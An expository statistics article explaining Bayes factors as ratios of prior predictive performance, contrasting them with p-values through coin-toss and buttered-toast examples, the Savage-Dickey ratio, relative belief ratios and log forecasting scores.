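# Bayes factors as relative prior predictive performance, and how they differ from p-values

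## What a hypothesis must say before data can test it

Statisticians use Bayes factors and p-values to judge hypotheses. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses. It is the probability that the observed data had under one hypothesis before anyone saw them, divided by the probability they had under the other. A p-value involves only the null hypothesis, and is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if that hypothesis is true. P-values appear in research papers across medicine, psychology and biology. Bayes factors are rarer, though *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) lists uses in fields from astrophysics to forensics. The two numbers can support opposite conclusions on the same data, although many readers take them for rival measures of the same thing.

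Neither number exists until somebody has turned an idea into probabilities.

### Hypotheses and their parameters

Data cannot yet test the claim "this coin is odd", because the claim doesn't specify the probability of any number of heads. No number of heads can therefore count against it by a definite amount. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, required that a testable hypothesis concern the probabilities of the possible results of some trial. In that sense, a hypothesis (many statisticians say "model") assigns a probability to every possible result, whether or not it occurred.

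Suppose that someone tosses a coin 100 times and gets 61 heads. The null hypothesis, H0, is that the chance of heads is 0.5 on every toss, whatever happens on the other tosses. Before the first toss, H0 fixes a probability for each of the 101 possible totals, from no heads to 100. We will compare H0 with several alternatives, calling each one H1 in turn. Under one, the chance of heads is 0.6. Under another, it could be anything from 0 to 1, with no value favoured. A third also leaves the chance open but keeps it near 0.5, as one might expect of an ordinary coin.

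All of these hypotheses use the same formula. If θ (theta) stands for the chance of heads, the probability of k heads in 100 tosses is

P(k heads) = C(100, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of different orders in which k heads can fall among 100 tosses. The hypotheses differ only in what they assume about θ, which is the parameter. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described parameters as the few numbers that specify a whole distribution. The coin needs one. The bell-shaped normal distribution needs two, a mean for its centre and a standard deviation for its spread. The word occurs 57 times in Fisher's memoir, which was its first appearance in the modern statistical sense according to *How Ronald Fisher Became a Mathematical Statistician*.

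Neyman and Pearson also distinguished simple from composite hypotheses. A simple hypothesis, such as "θ is 0.5" or "θ is 0.6", specifies the probabilities completely. A composite hypothesis, such as "θ is between 0 and 1", gives the form of the distribution but leaves at least one parameter open. A null hypothesis can also be composite. Neyman and Pearson's example is a normal distribution with a fixed mean and an unspecified standard deviation.

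### Likelihood

The table below gives the probability of three of the 101 possible totals under three values of θ.

| Chance of heads (θ) | 50 heads | 61 heads | 70 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0796 | 0.0071 | 0.00002 |
| 0.6 | 0.0103 | 0.0799 | 0.0100 |
| 0.7 | 0.00001 | 0.0130 | 0.0868 |

Each row gives the probabilities of different totals under one simple hypothesis, and its entries would add up to 1 if it included all 101 totals. The column for 61 heads gives the probability of the observed result under each value of θ in the table. These probabilities are the likelihoods of those values. They need not add up to 1, because each comes from a different hypothesis. A likelihood of 0.0799 for θ = 0.6 therefore does not mean that there is an 8% chance that θ is 0.6.

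Fisher coined the term "likelihood" to distinguish these two things. Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by "Inverse Probability" in 1912–1922?*, reports that Fisher had used the older phrase "inverse probability" in several senses before defining likelihood in 1921 to make the meaning clear. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, wrote that likelihood gives an order of preference among possible populations but does not obey the laws of probability.

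Fisher's definition requires only that the likelihood be *proportional* to the probability of the data. Suppose the experimenter recorded the order of the tosses as well as the total. Any particular sequence with 61 heads has probability θ^61 × (1 − θ)^39. This is smaller than the probability of the total by a factor of about 9 × 10^27, but the factor is the same for every θ, so comparisons between values of θ don't change.

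On a continuous scale, any exact value, such as a height of 1.7 metres to infinitely many decimal places, has probability zero. A hypothesis about continuous data therefore gives each value a density, meaning probability per unit of measurement, and this density is the likelihood. Multiplying the density by the width of a narrow range gives the probability of a result inside that range. If heights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the density at the mean is about 5.7 per metre, which is too large to be a probability, and the chance of a height within a given millimetre there is about 0.0057. When two hypotheses concern the same measurement, the width of the range cancels out of the comparison, so their densities can be compared directly.

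### Two things called "prior"

Under H0 the probability of 61 heads is 0.0071. Under the composite hypothesis that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 1, the probability depends on θ. It is 0.0799 if θ is 0.6, 0.0130 if θ is 0.7 and practically zero if θ is 0.1. To get a single figure, we must decide how much weight to give each value of θ. These weights are the prior on the parameters. "No value favoured" is one such prior, which spreads the weight evenly. The prior is part of the hypothesis, so two people who both suspect a bias of unknown size but weight the values differently hold different hypotheses and will have different probabilities for 61 heads. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, a widely used review, call the need for these weights both good and bad, because they let an investigator bring in outside knowledge about the parameter but are hard to choose when there is none.

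Statisticians also use "prior" in a separate sense, for the probability of a whole hypothesis before seeing the data, which is often conveniently expressed as odds. Turing's wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015) defines the odds of an event with probability P as P/(1 − P), so a probability of 0.2 gives odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds of two hypotheses are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other before seeing the data, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. Someone who thinks biased coins are very rare might set the prior odds of H1 against H0 at 1 to 1,000, but this doesn't affect how probable 61 heads would be if the coin were biased.

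Jeffreys (1935), *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, uses both kinds of prior in its opening pages. Harold Jeffreys wanted to know whether two large populations contain the same proportion of members with some property. He gave "the same" and "different" a prior probability of one half each, which makes the prior odds even. Under "the same", he gave the common proportion a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Under "different", he gave the two proportions independent uniform priors over that range. He added at the end of the paper that if prior probabilities of one half are wrong for a given problem, the ratio he had calculated is still the posterior odds divided by the prior odds.

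The halves were a convention for somebody with no relevant information. In a 1932 example reconstructed by Etz and Wagenmakers, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane could get better figures from biology. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes with probability 11/12. If they do, new combinations of the two traits appear in half of the offspring. If the genes share a chromosome, the rate could be anything from 0 to one half, and Haldane spread the weight evenly over that range. The prior odds are therefore 11 to 1 for different chromosomes, and the even spread is the prior on the parameter, the rate of new combinations. With 160 new combinations in 400 seedlings, the probability that the genes were on different chromosomes fell from 11/12 to 0.028.

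The odds between two hypotheses don't account for any others. Turing gives the example of three intercepted messages that all have V as their 17th letter and G as their 18th. He guessed that the prior probability of a cipher with a rule fixing these letters was about 1 in 5,000,000, and found that the three messages brought the odds to roughly 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. He then called the argument partly fallacious because it allowed only for a fixed rule or random letters. VG might instead have been the cipher's substitute for a common pair such as TH.

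### Two questions about 61 heads

On its own, the probability of 0.0071 under the fair coin means very little. Even 50 heads, the most probable total under H0, has a probability of only 0.08, and in a million tosses of a fair coin every total has a probability below 0.001. Neyman and Pearson made the same point about the angle between two stars. Any exact value on a continuous scale has probability zero, so a small probability cannot by itself be evidence against chance. We need to compare the 0.0071 with something else, and there are two candidates.

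We can compare the probability of 61 heads under one hypothesis with its probability under a rival. The ratio of these probabilities is a Bayes factor, which shows which hypothesis made the result more probable, and by what factor.

The other is the probability of the remaining totals under H0 itself. A p-value uses it to measure how unusual a result like 61 heads would be if the coin were fair.

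### Where the two numbers came from

The p-value is older than the Bayes factor. Karl Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, introduced a general way to compute the probability, P, of deviations from theory at least as large as those observed. One of his examples used counts of how many dice showed a five or a six in each of 26,306 throws of twelve dice. Fives and sixes had come up more often than expected, and Pearson found that deviations at least this large had a probability of 0.000016 if the dice were fair. To calculate this, he needed only the frequencies expected from fair dice, not a hypothesis about how the dice might be loaded.

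Ronald Fisher's 1925 handbook brought such "tests of significance" to working biologists. In it, Fisher called P = 0.05 a convenient limit for judging a deviation significant, since it corresponds to about two standard deviations. *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* credits Fisher with the first formal statement of that criterion but finds the convention in earlier rules of thumb. Fisher's handbook also dismissed inverse probability, reasoning from data to the probability of a hypothesis, as "founded upon an error". Neyman and Pearson (Egon, Karl's son) took a different approach in 1933. They doubted that any test could give valuable evidence about one particular hypothesis, and looked instead for rules of behaviour that would keep a person from being wrong too often in the long run.

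Jeffreys came from the tradition that Fisher dismissed. Etz and Wagenmakers recount how he and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch worked on a puzzle about general laws between 1919 and 1923. The puzzle assumes a population of n things in which every possible number with some property is equally probable. If m things are drawn and all have the property, the probability that all n have it is only (m + 1)/(n + 1). For example, if a thousand trees out of a million are checked and all bear apples, the law "all of these trees bear apples" has a probability of about one in a thousand. Wrinch and Jeffreys thought this absurd, so they gave the law itself a share of the prior probability, whatever the size of the population. Jeffreys's later tests treat a null hypothesis such as "no difference" the same way. In 1921 the pair also wrote Bayes' theorem in terms of odds, which makes the Bayes factor a separate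 term.

Jeffreys's tests came after a dispute with Fisher in 1933–34, which Aldrich (2005) describes in *The Statistical Education of Harold Jeffreys*. Jeffreys's 1935 paper opens with a complaint about the usual practice of calling a difference significant once it exceeds a "rather arbitrary multiple of the standard error", which is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate. He published *Further significance tests* in 1936 and a full treatment in his book *Theory of Probability* (1939).

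Alan Turing arrived at the same ratio while breaking German naval codes. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, dates the work to 1940 or 1941. I. J. Good was Turing's main statistical assistant at the time and later used the name "Bayes factor" in print; Turing had called it just "factor". Most of the hypotheses in the codebreaking were simple, so the factor was a ratio of two likelihoods and required no prior on any parameter. Jeffreys compared his null hypotheses with composite alternatives, which do require one. Historians generally treat the two discoveries as independent, but the evidence is thin. Turing was a fellow of a Cambridge college while Jeffreys was lecturing on probability at the university, and Good could say only that Turing never mentioned any influence.

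Jeffreys called his procedures "significance tests", Fisher's term. Kass and Raftery consider the label misleading because Jeffreys compared the predictions of two competing theories, whereas Fisher's tests involve only the null hypothesis.

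## How a Bayes factor is computed from what each hypothesis predicted

When a hypothesis does not fix θ, the chance of heads, its marginal likelihood is the average likelihood over the values of θ it allows, weighted by its prior on θ. A Bayes factor is one hypothesis's marginal likelihood divided by another's.

### Averaging over the parameter

Suppose that H1 allows only eleven values of θ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and gives each the same weight, 1/11. Given 61 heads, the likelihood is 0.0799 for θ = 0.6, 0.0130 for 0.7 and 0.0071 for 0.5. The likelihoods of the other eight values total less than 0.00002. Multiplying each likelihood by 1/11 and adding the results gives 0.0091.

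With steps of 0.01 instead, the average is 0.0098. As the steps shrink further, the sum becomes an integral:

p(y | H) = ∫ p(y | θ, H) p(θ | H) dθ

Here y stands for the data and the vertical bar means "given". The first term inside the integral is the likelihood of θ, and the second is the prior density at θ. A simple hypothesis such as H0 has no free parameter to average over, so its marginal likelihood is its likelihood.

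The uniform prior, which favours no value between 0 and 1, has a density of 1 over the whole range. The marginal likelihood is then

C(100, 61) × ∫ θ^61 (1 − θ)^39 dθ = C(100, 61) × (61! × 39!)/101! = 1/101 ≈ 0.0099.

The factorials cancel in the same way for any other total, so this hypothesis gives each of the 101 possible totals the same probability. You can also see this without calculus. Suppose 101 balls, one of them red, land at random points along a line one metre long. The red ball's distance from the left end is θ, and every ball to its left counts as a head, so each of the other 100 balls has a chance θ of being a head. The red ball is equally likely to be in any position from first to 101st, counting from the left, so the number of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

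These 101 equal probabilities are the prior predictive distribution of H1, and they could be calculated before the first toss. The prior predictive distribution of H0 is a hump centred on 50 heads. After the tosses, only the probability that each distribution assigns to 61 heads matters. This probability is the hypothesis's marginal likelihood, also called the "integrated likelihood" or "predictive probability".

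Kass and Raftery warn that computing a Bayes factor requires keeping all the constants in each likelihood. For example, the probability of the total is about 9 × 10^27 times the probability of a particular sequence with that total, and this factor cancels only if we describe the data the same way under both hypotheses.

Few integrals are this easy to solve. The simplest general method is simulation: a computer draws many values of θ from the prior, calculates the likelihood of each and averages them. Kass and Raftery explain that this is inefficient when the data confine θ to a small part of the prior's range, because most draws then add almost nothing to the average. With the uniform prior and 61 heads, four-fifths of the draws fall outside the range from 0.5 to 0.7 and contribute only about 4% of the summed likelihood.

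### From marginal likelihoods to odds

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis after the data:

P(H1 | y) = p(y | H1) × P(H1) / p(y)

The same equation holds for H0. The term p(y) is the overall probability of the data, averaged over every hypothesis under consideration. It is often hard to work out, since it requires a full list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. It is the same in both equations, though, so it disappears when we divide one by the other:

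P(H1 | y) / P(H0 | y) = [p(y | H1) / p(y | H0)] × [P(H1) / P(H0)]

The posterior odds are the Bayes factor times the prior odds. In Haldane's *Primula* example, the seedlings were about 386 times as probable if the two genes shared a chromosome as if they did not. This Bayes factor turned prior odds of 11 to 1 against a shared chromosome into posterior odds of about 35 to 1 in favour.

People who start from different prior odds all multiply them by the same Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery give this as the reason for treating the Bayes factor as the evidence itself, the change that the data make to any prior opinion.

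For the coin, the Bayes factor for the uniform H1 against H0 (BF10) is 0.0099/0.0071, or about 1.4. Someone who began with even odds would now give the fair coin a probability of 0.42.

### The same 61 heads against different rivals

The table compares the fair coin with five versions of H1.

| H1 | Probability of 61 heads under H1 | BF10 |
|---|---|---|
| θ is 0.9 | 1.5 × 10^-14 | 2 × 10^-12 |
| θ is anywhere from 0 to 1, uniform prior | 0.0099 | 1.4 |
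| θ is 0.7 | 0.0130 | 1.8 |
| θ is 0.6 | 0.0799 | 11.2 |
| θ is 0.61 | 0.0816 | 11.5 |

The data and H0 are the same in every row, so only the rival hypothesis's predictions move the Bayes factor from strong support for the fair coin to moderate support for a biased one. In the first row, the result favours the fair coin by almost 500 billion to one. Although 61 heads is more than a fair coin would give on average, a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads would hardly ever give so few.

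The last row uses the observed proportion, 0.61, which fits the data best but which nobody had a reason to propose before the tosses. Its BF10 of 11.5 is an upper limit for these data. Any prior on θ gives a BF10 that is an average over the values of θ it allows, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it.

### Averaging and maximising

A common alternative to averaging is to use the likelihood at the best-fitting value of θ. Dividing this by the likelihood of H0 gives the maximised likelihood ratio, which is 11.5 for 61 heads. The next table compares this ratio with the Bayes factor for the uniform prior.

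| Heads in 100 tosses | Probability under the fair coin | Probability under the uniform prior | BF10 | Maximised likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0796 | 0.0099 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 55 | 0.0485 | 0.0099 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 0.0108 | 0.0099 | 0.91 | 7.5 |
| 61 | 0.0071 | 0.0099 | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| 70 | 0.00002 | 0.0099 | 427 | 3,745 |

The maximised ratio can never fall below 1, because 0.5 is one of the values available to H1. A hypothesis with a free parameter always fits at least as well as the special case in which that parameter is fixed, so this ratio alone can never favour H0, the fair coin. The Bayes factor can favour H0, and does so by 8 to 1 at 50 heads.

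The difference arises because the probabilities in a prior predictive distribution must add up to 1. In *Teaching Bayes' Theorem*, Rouder and Morey (2019) stress to their students that raising the probability of one outcome means lowering that of others. In their example of ten tosses, the uniform prior gives each of the eleven possible numbers of heads a probability of 0.091. The fair-coin hypothesis gives five heads a probability of 0.246 and two heads only 0.044. Five heads therefore favours the fair coin by 2.7 to 1, and two heads favours the uniform prior by about 2 to 1.

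With 100 tosses, the fair coin hypothesis puts 96% of its probability on totals from 40 to 60, while the uniform prior puts only 21% there. The uniform prior spreads the rest over totals such as 5 or 95, so it assigns a lower probability than the fair coin hypothesis to a total of 52. The Bayes factor favors the uniform prior only when the total falls outside the range from 40 to 60. A total of 61 is just outside that range, which is why its Bayes factor is so close to 1.

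If we take the best-fitting θ separately for each of the 101 totals, the resulting probabilities add up to about 13 rather than 1, so they could not have been a forecast made in advance. For 61 heads, averaging over the uniform prior gives only 12% of the best-fitting likelihood, because most of the prior weight was on values of θ that made 61 heads much less likely. The size of this reduction depends on how widely the prior is spread. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between the two hypotheses' logarithmic forecasting scores.

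The Schwarz criterion, from which the widely used Bayesian information criterion (BIC) comes, approximates the Bayes factor by dividing the maximised ratio by the square root of the sample size for each extra parameter in H1. For the coin this gives 11.5/10, or 1.15, compared with an exact Bayes factor of 1.39. The approximation is attractive because it requires no prior. Kass and Raftery point out that it doesn't converge on the correct Bayes factor even in very large samples, although on a logarithmic scale the error becomes relatively small.

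Maximising doesn't require a prior either, and classical tests later allow for the advantage it gives H1 by working out how large the ratio tends to be when H0 is true. The usual theory for large samples requires H0 to be a special case of H1, but Bayes factors have no such restriction. In one of Kass and Raftery's applications, the frequency of high-ozone days in Houston might have stayed constant, fallen gradually or dropped abruptly. Neither kind of fall is a special case of the other, and Kass and Raftery knew of no classical test to compare them.

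### Buttered toast

The coin examples changed one rival hypothesis at a time. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015) compare several hypotheses with each other in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, and use the result to argue for a general view of evidence.

Their question is whether toast tends to land butter side down, as Murphy's law ("anything that can go wrong will go wrong") might suggest. In their invented data, a research assistant goes through security footage from a breakfast restaurant and finds 50 falls, of which 30 ended butter side down. There are four hypotheses about θ, which is now the chance of landing on the butter:

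- The toast is unbiased, so θ is exactly 0.5. The probability of 30 out of 50 is 0.042.
- The toast may be biased in either direction. The prior peaks at 0.5 and is symmetric, and the marginal likelihood is 0.037.
- Murphy's law holds, so θ is above 0.5. This hypothesis uses only the upper half of the same prior, and its marginal likelihood is 0.066.
- θ is below 0.5, with the lower half of the prior. One colleague in the story proposes this on the ground that Murphy's law should also ruin any test of Murphy's law. The marginal likelihood is 0.007.

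The Bayes factor is 1.145 for unbiased toast against a bias in either direction, 1.585 for Murphy's law against unbiased toast, and 9.82 for Murphy's law against its opposite. The same 30 falls are thus weak evidence for unbiased toast over a bias in either direction, and weak evidence for Murphy's law over unbiased toast. The hypothesis of a bias in either direction does worse than Murphy's law because it puts half of its prior weight on values below 0.5, so its marginal likelihood is the average of those for Murphy's law (0.066) and its opposite (0.007).

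Multiplying 1.585 by 1.145 shows that the data also favour Murphy's law over a bias in either direction, by about 1.8 to 1. Murphy's law is one half of the broader hypothesis, so it can't be the more probable of the two, but the data can still raise its probability by a larger factor. Some critics call such results incoherent. Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023), in *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, answer that probability measures belief and evidence measures a change in belief.

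### Evidence as relational and relative

Morey and colleagues start from the idea that the evidence in data is the effect the data should have on our evaluation of a theory. Data bear on a hypothesis only if the hypothesis gave them some probability. Morey and colleagues therefore call evidence "relational", meaning that it is a relation between data and hypotheses.

They also argue that evidence is "relative", meaning that data can support a hypothesis only in comparison with another. If a hypothesis made the data very probable but all of its rivals did too, perhaps because the result was easy to predict, the data give no reason to prefer it. Likewise, a result that was improbable under every hypothesis doesn't count against any one of them. If we also assume that degrees of belief are probabilities, Bayes' theorem leads to the Bayes factor as the measure of this relative support.

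The first of these claims is hard to object to. The second is more open to dispute, and Morey and colleagues accept that more absolute notions of evidence are conceivable. In one of their examples, the data are 010101010101 and every hypothesis under comparison treats the digits as independent, with a constant chance of a 1. The data then support a chance of one half, and the comparison misses the alternating pattern because none of the hypotheses allowed for it. They conclude that evidence depends, and should depend, on which hypotheses somebody has chosen to consider. But a person looking at the sequence can see that all of these hypotheses are probably wrong before thinking of a better one, and a ratio between two of them can't show that. Morey and colleagues partly concede this when they distinguish comparing hypotheses from selecting one, because the hypothesis with the most support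 in a set may still fit the data badly.

### Reading the Bayes factor from a posterior density

When H0 fixes a parameter that H1 leaves open, there is another way to get the same number. We apply Bayes' theorem within H1, to the values of θ, and rearrange it:

p(θ | y, H1) / p(θ | H1) = p(y | θ, H1) / p(y | H1)

The left side is the posterior density at θ divided by the prior density, which is the factor by which the data changed the density at θ. When θ is 0.5, the numerator on the right is the probability of the data under a fair coin. This is the marginal likelihood of H0, so the right side is BF01.

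The uniform prior has a density of 1 at 0.5. After 61 heads the density there is 0.718, so BF01 is 0.718 and BF10 is 1/0.718, or 1.39, as before. In the toast example, 30 falls out of 50 raised the density at 0.5 by a factor of 1.145, which is also the Bayes factor for unbiased toast against a bias in either direction.

This is the Savage–Dickey density ratio, named after the statisticians Leonard Savage and James Dickey. *A tutorial on generalizing the default Bayesian t-test* (2018) explains that the ratio is practical because it replaces an integration with estimating two densities at one point. Standard software already produces draws from the posterior, and the prior density is usually known. The estimate does depend on an accurate posterior density at that point. *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling* (2026), which uses the ratio to test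 whether pairs of variables are independent given the others, notes that an approximate posterior that is too narrow exaggerates the evidence for independence if its peak is close to zero, the value under test, and understates that evidence otherwise.

The shortcut also has a condition when there are parameters besides the one being tested. Suppose we want to test whether the mean of a normal distribution is zero, but don't know its variance. Both hypotheses then need a prior on the variance. According to *A Generalization of the Savage-Dickey Density Ratio* (2020), the ratio equals the Bayes factor when H0's prior on the variance is the same as H1's prior on the variance given a mean of zero. If the two priors differ, the ratio needs a correction. The coin example has only one parameter, so this condition doesn't apply.

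A more abstract objection is that changing a density at a single point doesn't change the probability of any range of values, so mathematically the density at exactly 0.5 could be anything. Marin and Robert (2009), in *On resolving the Savage-Dickey paradox*, show that the ratio depends on choosing particular versions of the densities. Baskurt and Evans (2013), in *Hypothesis Assessment and Inequalities for Bayes Factors and Relative Belief Ratios*, reply that the density at a point should always be the limit of a range's probability divided by its width as the range shrinks to that point, so its value can't be chosen arbitrarily. Without such a rule, they say, we could set every density to zero at all rational numbers. Since instruments record only rational numbers, every observed likelihood would then be zero. Their reply seems sufficient for practical work, where densities are smooth.

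### The relative belief ratio

Michael Evans, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks that the relative belief ratio, the factor by which data change a hypothesis's probability, is a better measure of evidence than the Bayes factor. The ratio is the hypothesis's posterior probability divided by its prior probability or, for a single value on a continuous scale, the posterior density divided by the prior density. Under what Evans calls the principle of evidence, a ratio above 1 is evidence for the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

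Bayes factors obey the same rule, so a Bayes factor and a relative belief ratio always agree on the direction of the evidence when they use the same prior. A Bayes factor divides the marginal likelihood of a hypothesis by that of a rival, while the relative belief ratio divides it by p(y), the average marginal likelihood over all hypotheses, including the one under test. When there are only two hypotheses, the Bayes factor is the relative belief ratio of one divided by that of the other. Al-Labadi and colleagues see no point in this extra division, because if one relative belief ratio is above 1, the other must be below 1.

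Their more substantial complaint concerns continuous parameters. Under a continuous prior, the exact value 0.5 has probability zero and so has no odds to update. Jeffreys dealt with this by giving H0 a separate share of the prior probability. Al-Labadi and colleagues accept that this is sometimes appropriate but object to modifying a sound prior just to make a Bayes factor possible. The relative belief ratio uses the continuous prior unchanged and can be computed for every value of θ. For 61 heads, it is above 1 for values from about 0.51 to 0.71 and highest at 0.61, where it is 8.2. Evans calls the set of values where the ratio is above 1 the plausible region. Evans and Zheng (2026), in *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief*, recommend this region for estimating how many new particles an experiment has produced against a known background. They add that the region would be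 the same under any measure that follows the principle of evidence.

Al-Labadi and colleagues also test the mean of a normal distribution with unknown variance. As the sample mean moves ever further from the value under H0 while the spread of the sample stays the same, the Bayes factor for H0 should approach zero, but with a common choice of priors it levels off above zero. The relative belief ratio does approach zero. However, this Bayes factor uses the same prior on the variance under both hypotheses, which violates the Savage–Dickey condition. When that condition holds, the Bayes factor and the relative belief ratio are equal. The example is therefore an argument against that pair of priors more than against Bayes factors.

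Bayesian Spectacles' *Misconception*, a blog post by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, explains that when the relative belief ratio is used to compare whole hypotheses, it depends on their prior probabilities and so can rank evidence in the opposite order from the Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 4 for a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.9 corresponds to a relative belief ratio of 1.08, while a Bayes factor of only 2 for a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.1 corresponds to 1.82.

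The ratio also has a maximum, because no posterior probability can exceed 1. If the prior probability is one half, the maximum is 2. Posterior probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 then give ratios of 1.98 and 1.9998, which look almost the same, although the Bayes factors are 99 and 9,999. In the post's most extreme case, the hypotheses are "all zombies are hungry" and "not all zombies are hungry". One well-fed zombie refutes the first, so the Bayes factor for the second is infinite, while its relative belief ratio is 2.

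The ceiling also weakens another argument for Evans's position. Al-Labadi and colleagues show that, when H0 has a prior probability of one half, small changes to the rest of the prior affect the relative belief ratio proportionally less than the Bayes factor. This difference is large only when the evidence strongly favours H0, where the ratio can change little because it is already close to its ceiling of 2.

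Evans responds to the ceiling by saying that the size of the ratio was never meant to show the strength of the evidence. Al-Labadi and colleagues argue that the size of a Bayes factor doesn't show it either. In their example, the police pick a person at random from a population of 100,000 and find that they have a trait left at a crime scene, which 1,000 members of the population share. The Bayes factor for guilt is about 100, the threshold for what Jeffreys called decisive, yet the posterior probability of guilt is only 1 in 1,000. They conclude that the evidence is very weak, and that a posterior probability should measure its strength.

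Both sides would calculate the same probability of guilt. The prior odds were 1 to 99,999, and the trait improved them about a hundredfold. They disagree over whether "strength" should refer to the size of that change or to the final belief. The change is more useful for reporting data to other people. A detective who had already narrowed the suspects to ten could still multiply the odds by about 100, but could not use the figure of 1 in 1,000, because it depends on the original prior odds.

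For a continuous parameter, Evans measures strength by the posterior probability that the true value has a relative belief ratio no higher than that of the value under test. If the tested value's ratio is below 1, a small probability means strong evidence against it. For the fair coin and the uniform prior, this probability is about 0.03, so the evidence against fairness looks strong. Jeffreys's approach, with a prior probability of one half for exact fairness, gives fairness a posterior probability of 0.42. Both calculations start from the same ratio of 0.718, but Evans's treats 0.5 as one point in a continuous range, while Jeffreys's treats it as a special value that could be exactly right. There is a good reason to single out 0.5 for a coin, because its two sides are nearly alike. For a quantity such as the average rainfall in a town, it is hard to think of any value to single out.

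## The Bayes factor as a comparison of forecasting scores

The marginal likelihood of 61 heads treats the 100 tosses as a single result. But we can also use each hypothesis to forecast the tosses one at a time, basing each forecast on the results so far. Multiplying the probabilities that these forecasts assigned to the observed outcomes gives the marginal likelihood of the whole sequence.

### One toss at a time

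Suppose that a coin lands heads, heads, tails. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of these three results under a hypothesis H is

p(y1, y2, y3 | H) = p(y1 | H) × p(y2 | y1, H) × p(y3 | y1, y2, H)

The forecast for the first toss uses only the prior on θ, the chance of heads. Before each later toss, Bayes' theorem updates the distribution of θ using the tosses so far, and the next forecast is the average of θ under the updated distribution. The fair-coin hypothesis fixes θ at 1/2, so its forecast is always 1/2.

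Under the uniform prior, the first forecast is also 1/2, because that is the average value of θ. A head multiplies the weight on each value of θ by θ, which changes the density from 1 to 2θ and the average to 2/3. A second head changes the density to 3θ² and the average to 3/4, so the forecast for tails is 1/4. After k heads in m tosses, the forecast for another head is (k + 1)/(m + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

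| Toss | Result | Probability under the uniform prior | Probability under the fair coin | BF10 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | heads | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4/3 |
| 3 | tails | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The uniform prior's forecasts multiply to 1/12 and the fair coin's to 1/8, so BF10 is 2/3. The second head favoured the uniform prior, but the tail more than cancelled this, because by then the uniform prior's forecast for heads had risen to 3/4.

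If the tail had come first, the uniform prior's forecasts would have been 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and their product would still have been 1/12. The order of the results affects the individual forecasts but not the final Bayes factor.

Wagenmakers, Morey and Lee (2016), in *Bayesian Benefits for the Pragmatic Researcher*, emphasise that these are genuine predictions, since each one uses only earlier data. They update a Bayes factor after each of 31 Adam Sandler films to test whether box-office takings are unrelated to critics' ratings. After the last film, the data were 4.4 times as probable under "no correlation" as under a uniform prior on the correlation.

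### Log scores

Products of many probabilities soon become tiny, so it is easier to add logarithms. The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. It is zero when that probability is one and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. I. J. Good proposed this score in 1952. Kass and Raftery show that the logarithm of the Bayes factor is one hypothesis's total log score minus the other's.

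With natural logarithms, the uniform prior scores −0.69, −0.41 and −1.39 on the three tosses, a total of −2.48. The fair coin scores −0.69 each time and totals −2.08. The difference is −0.41, the logarithm of 2/3.

For a sequence of 100 tosses with 61 heads, the total log score is −68.98 for the uniform prior and −69.31 for the fair coin. A forecaster who gave each observed result a probability of 0.502 would match the uniform prior's total, while the fair coin gives each result 0.5, so the two hypotheses forecast almost equally well. The difference of 0.33 is the natural log of the Bayes factor of 1.4.

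Other ways of scoring forecasts generally give totals that depend on the order of the data. Suppose we count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and penalise each forecast by the squared difference between its probability of heads and the result. The uniform prior's total penalty is 0.92 for heads, heads, tails but 0.94 for heads, tails, heads. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that, under mild conditions, only the log score avoids this when the order carries no information. *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (2017) proposes a score based on the slope of the log density, and suggests averaging it over several orderings when the sample is small.

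### Weight of evidence

Good called the logarithm of the Bayes factor the "weight of evidence". In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), he derives it from a few requirements. The weight should depend only on the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. The final probability of the hypothesis should depend only on this weight and the initial probability. These conditions make the weight a function of the Bayes factor. Good then wants the weights of successive pieces of evidence to add up, like weights on a scale, and the logarithm has this property. Bayes' theorem becomes an addition:

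initial log-odds + weight of evidence = final log-odds

When the second piece of evidence depends on the first, we have to calculate its weight given the first, just as each coin forecast takes the earlier tosses into account.

Turing measured these weights in "bans", using base-10 logarithms. The name came from Banbury, the town where the stationery for the codebreaking work was printed. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5/4. Good thought this was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. The 61 heads favour the uniform prior over the fair coin by only 1.4 decibans.

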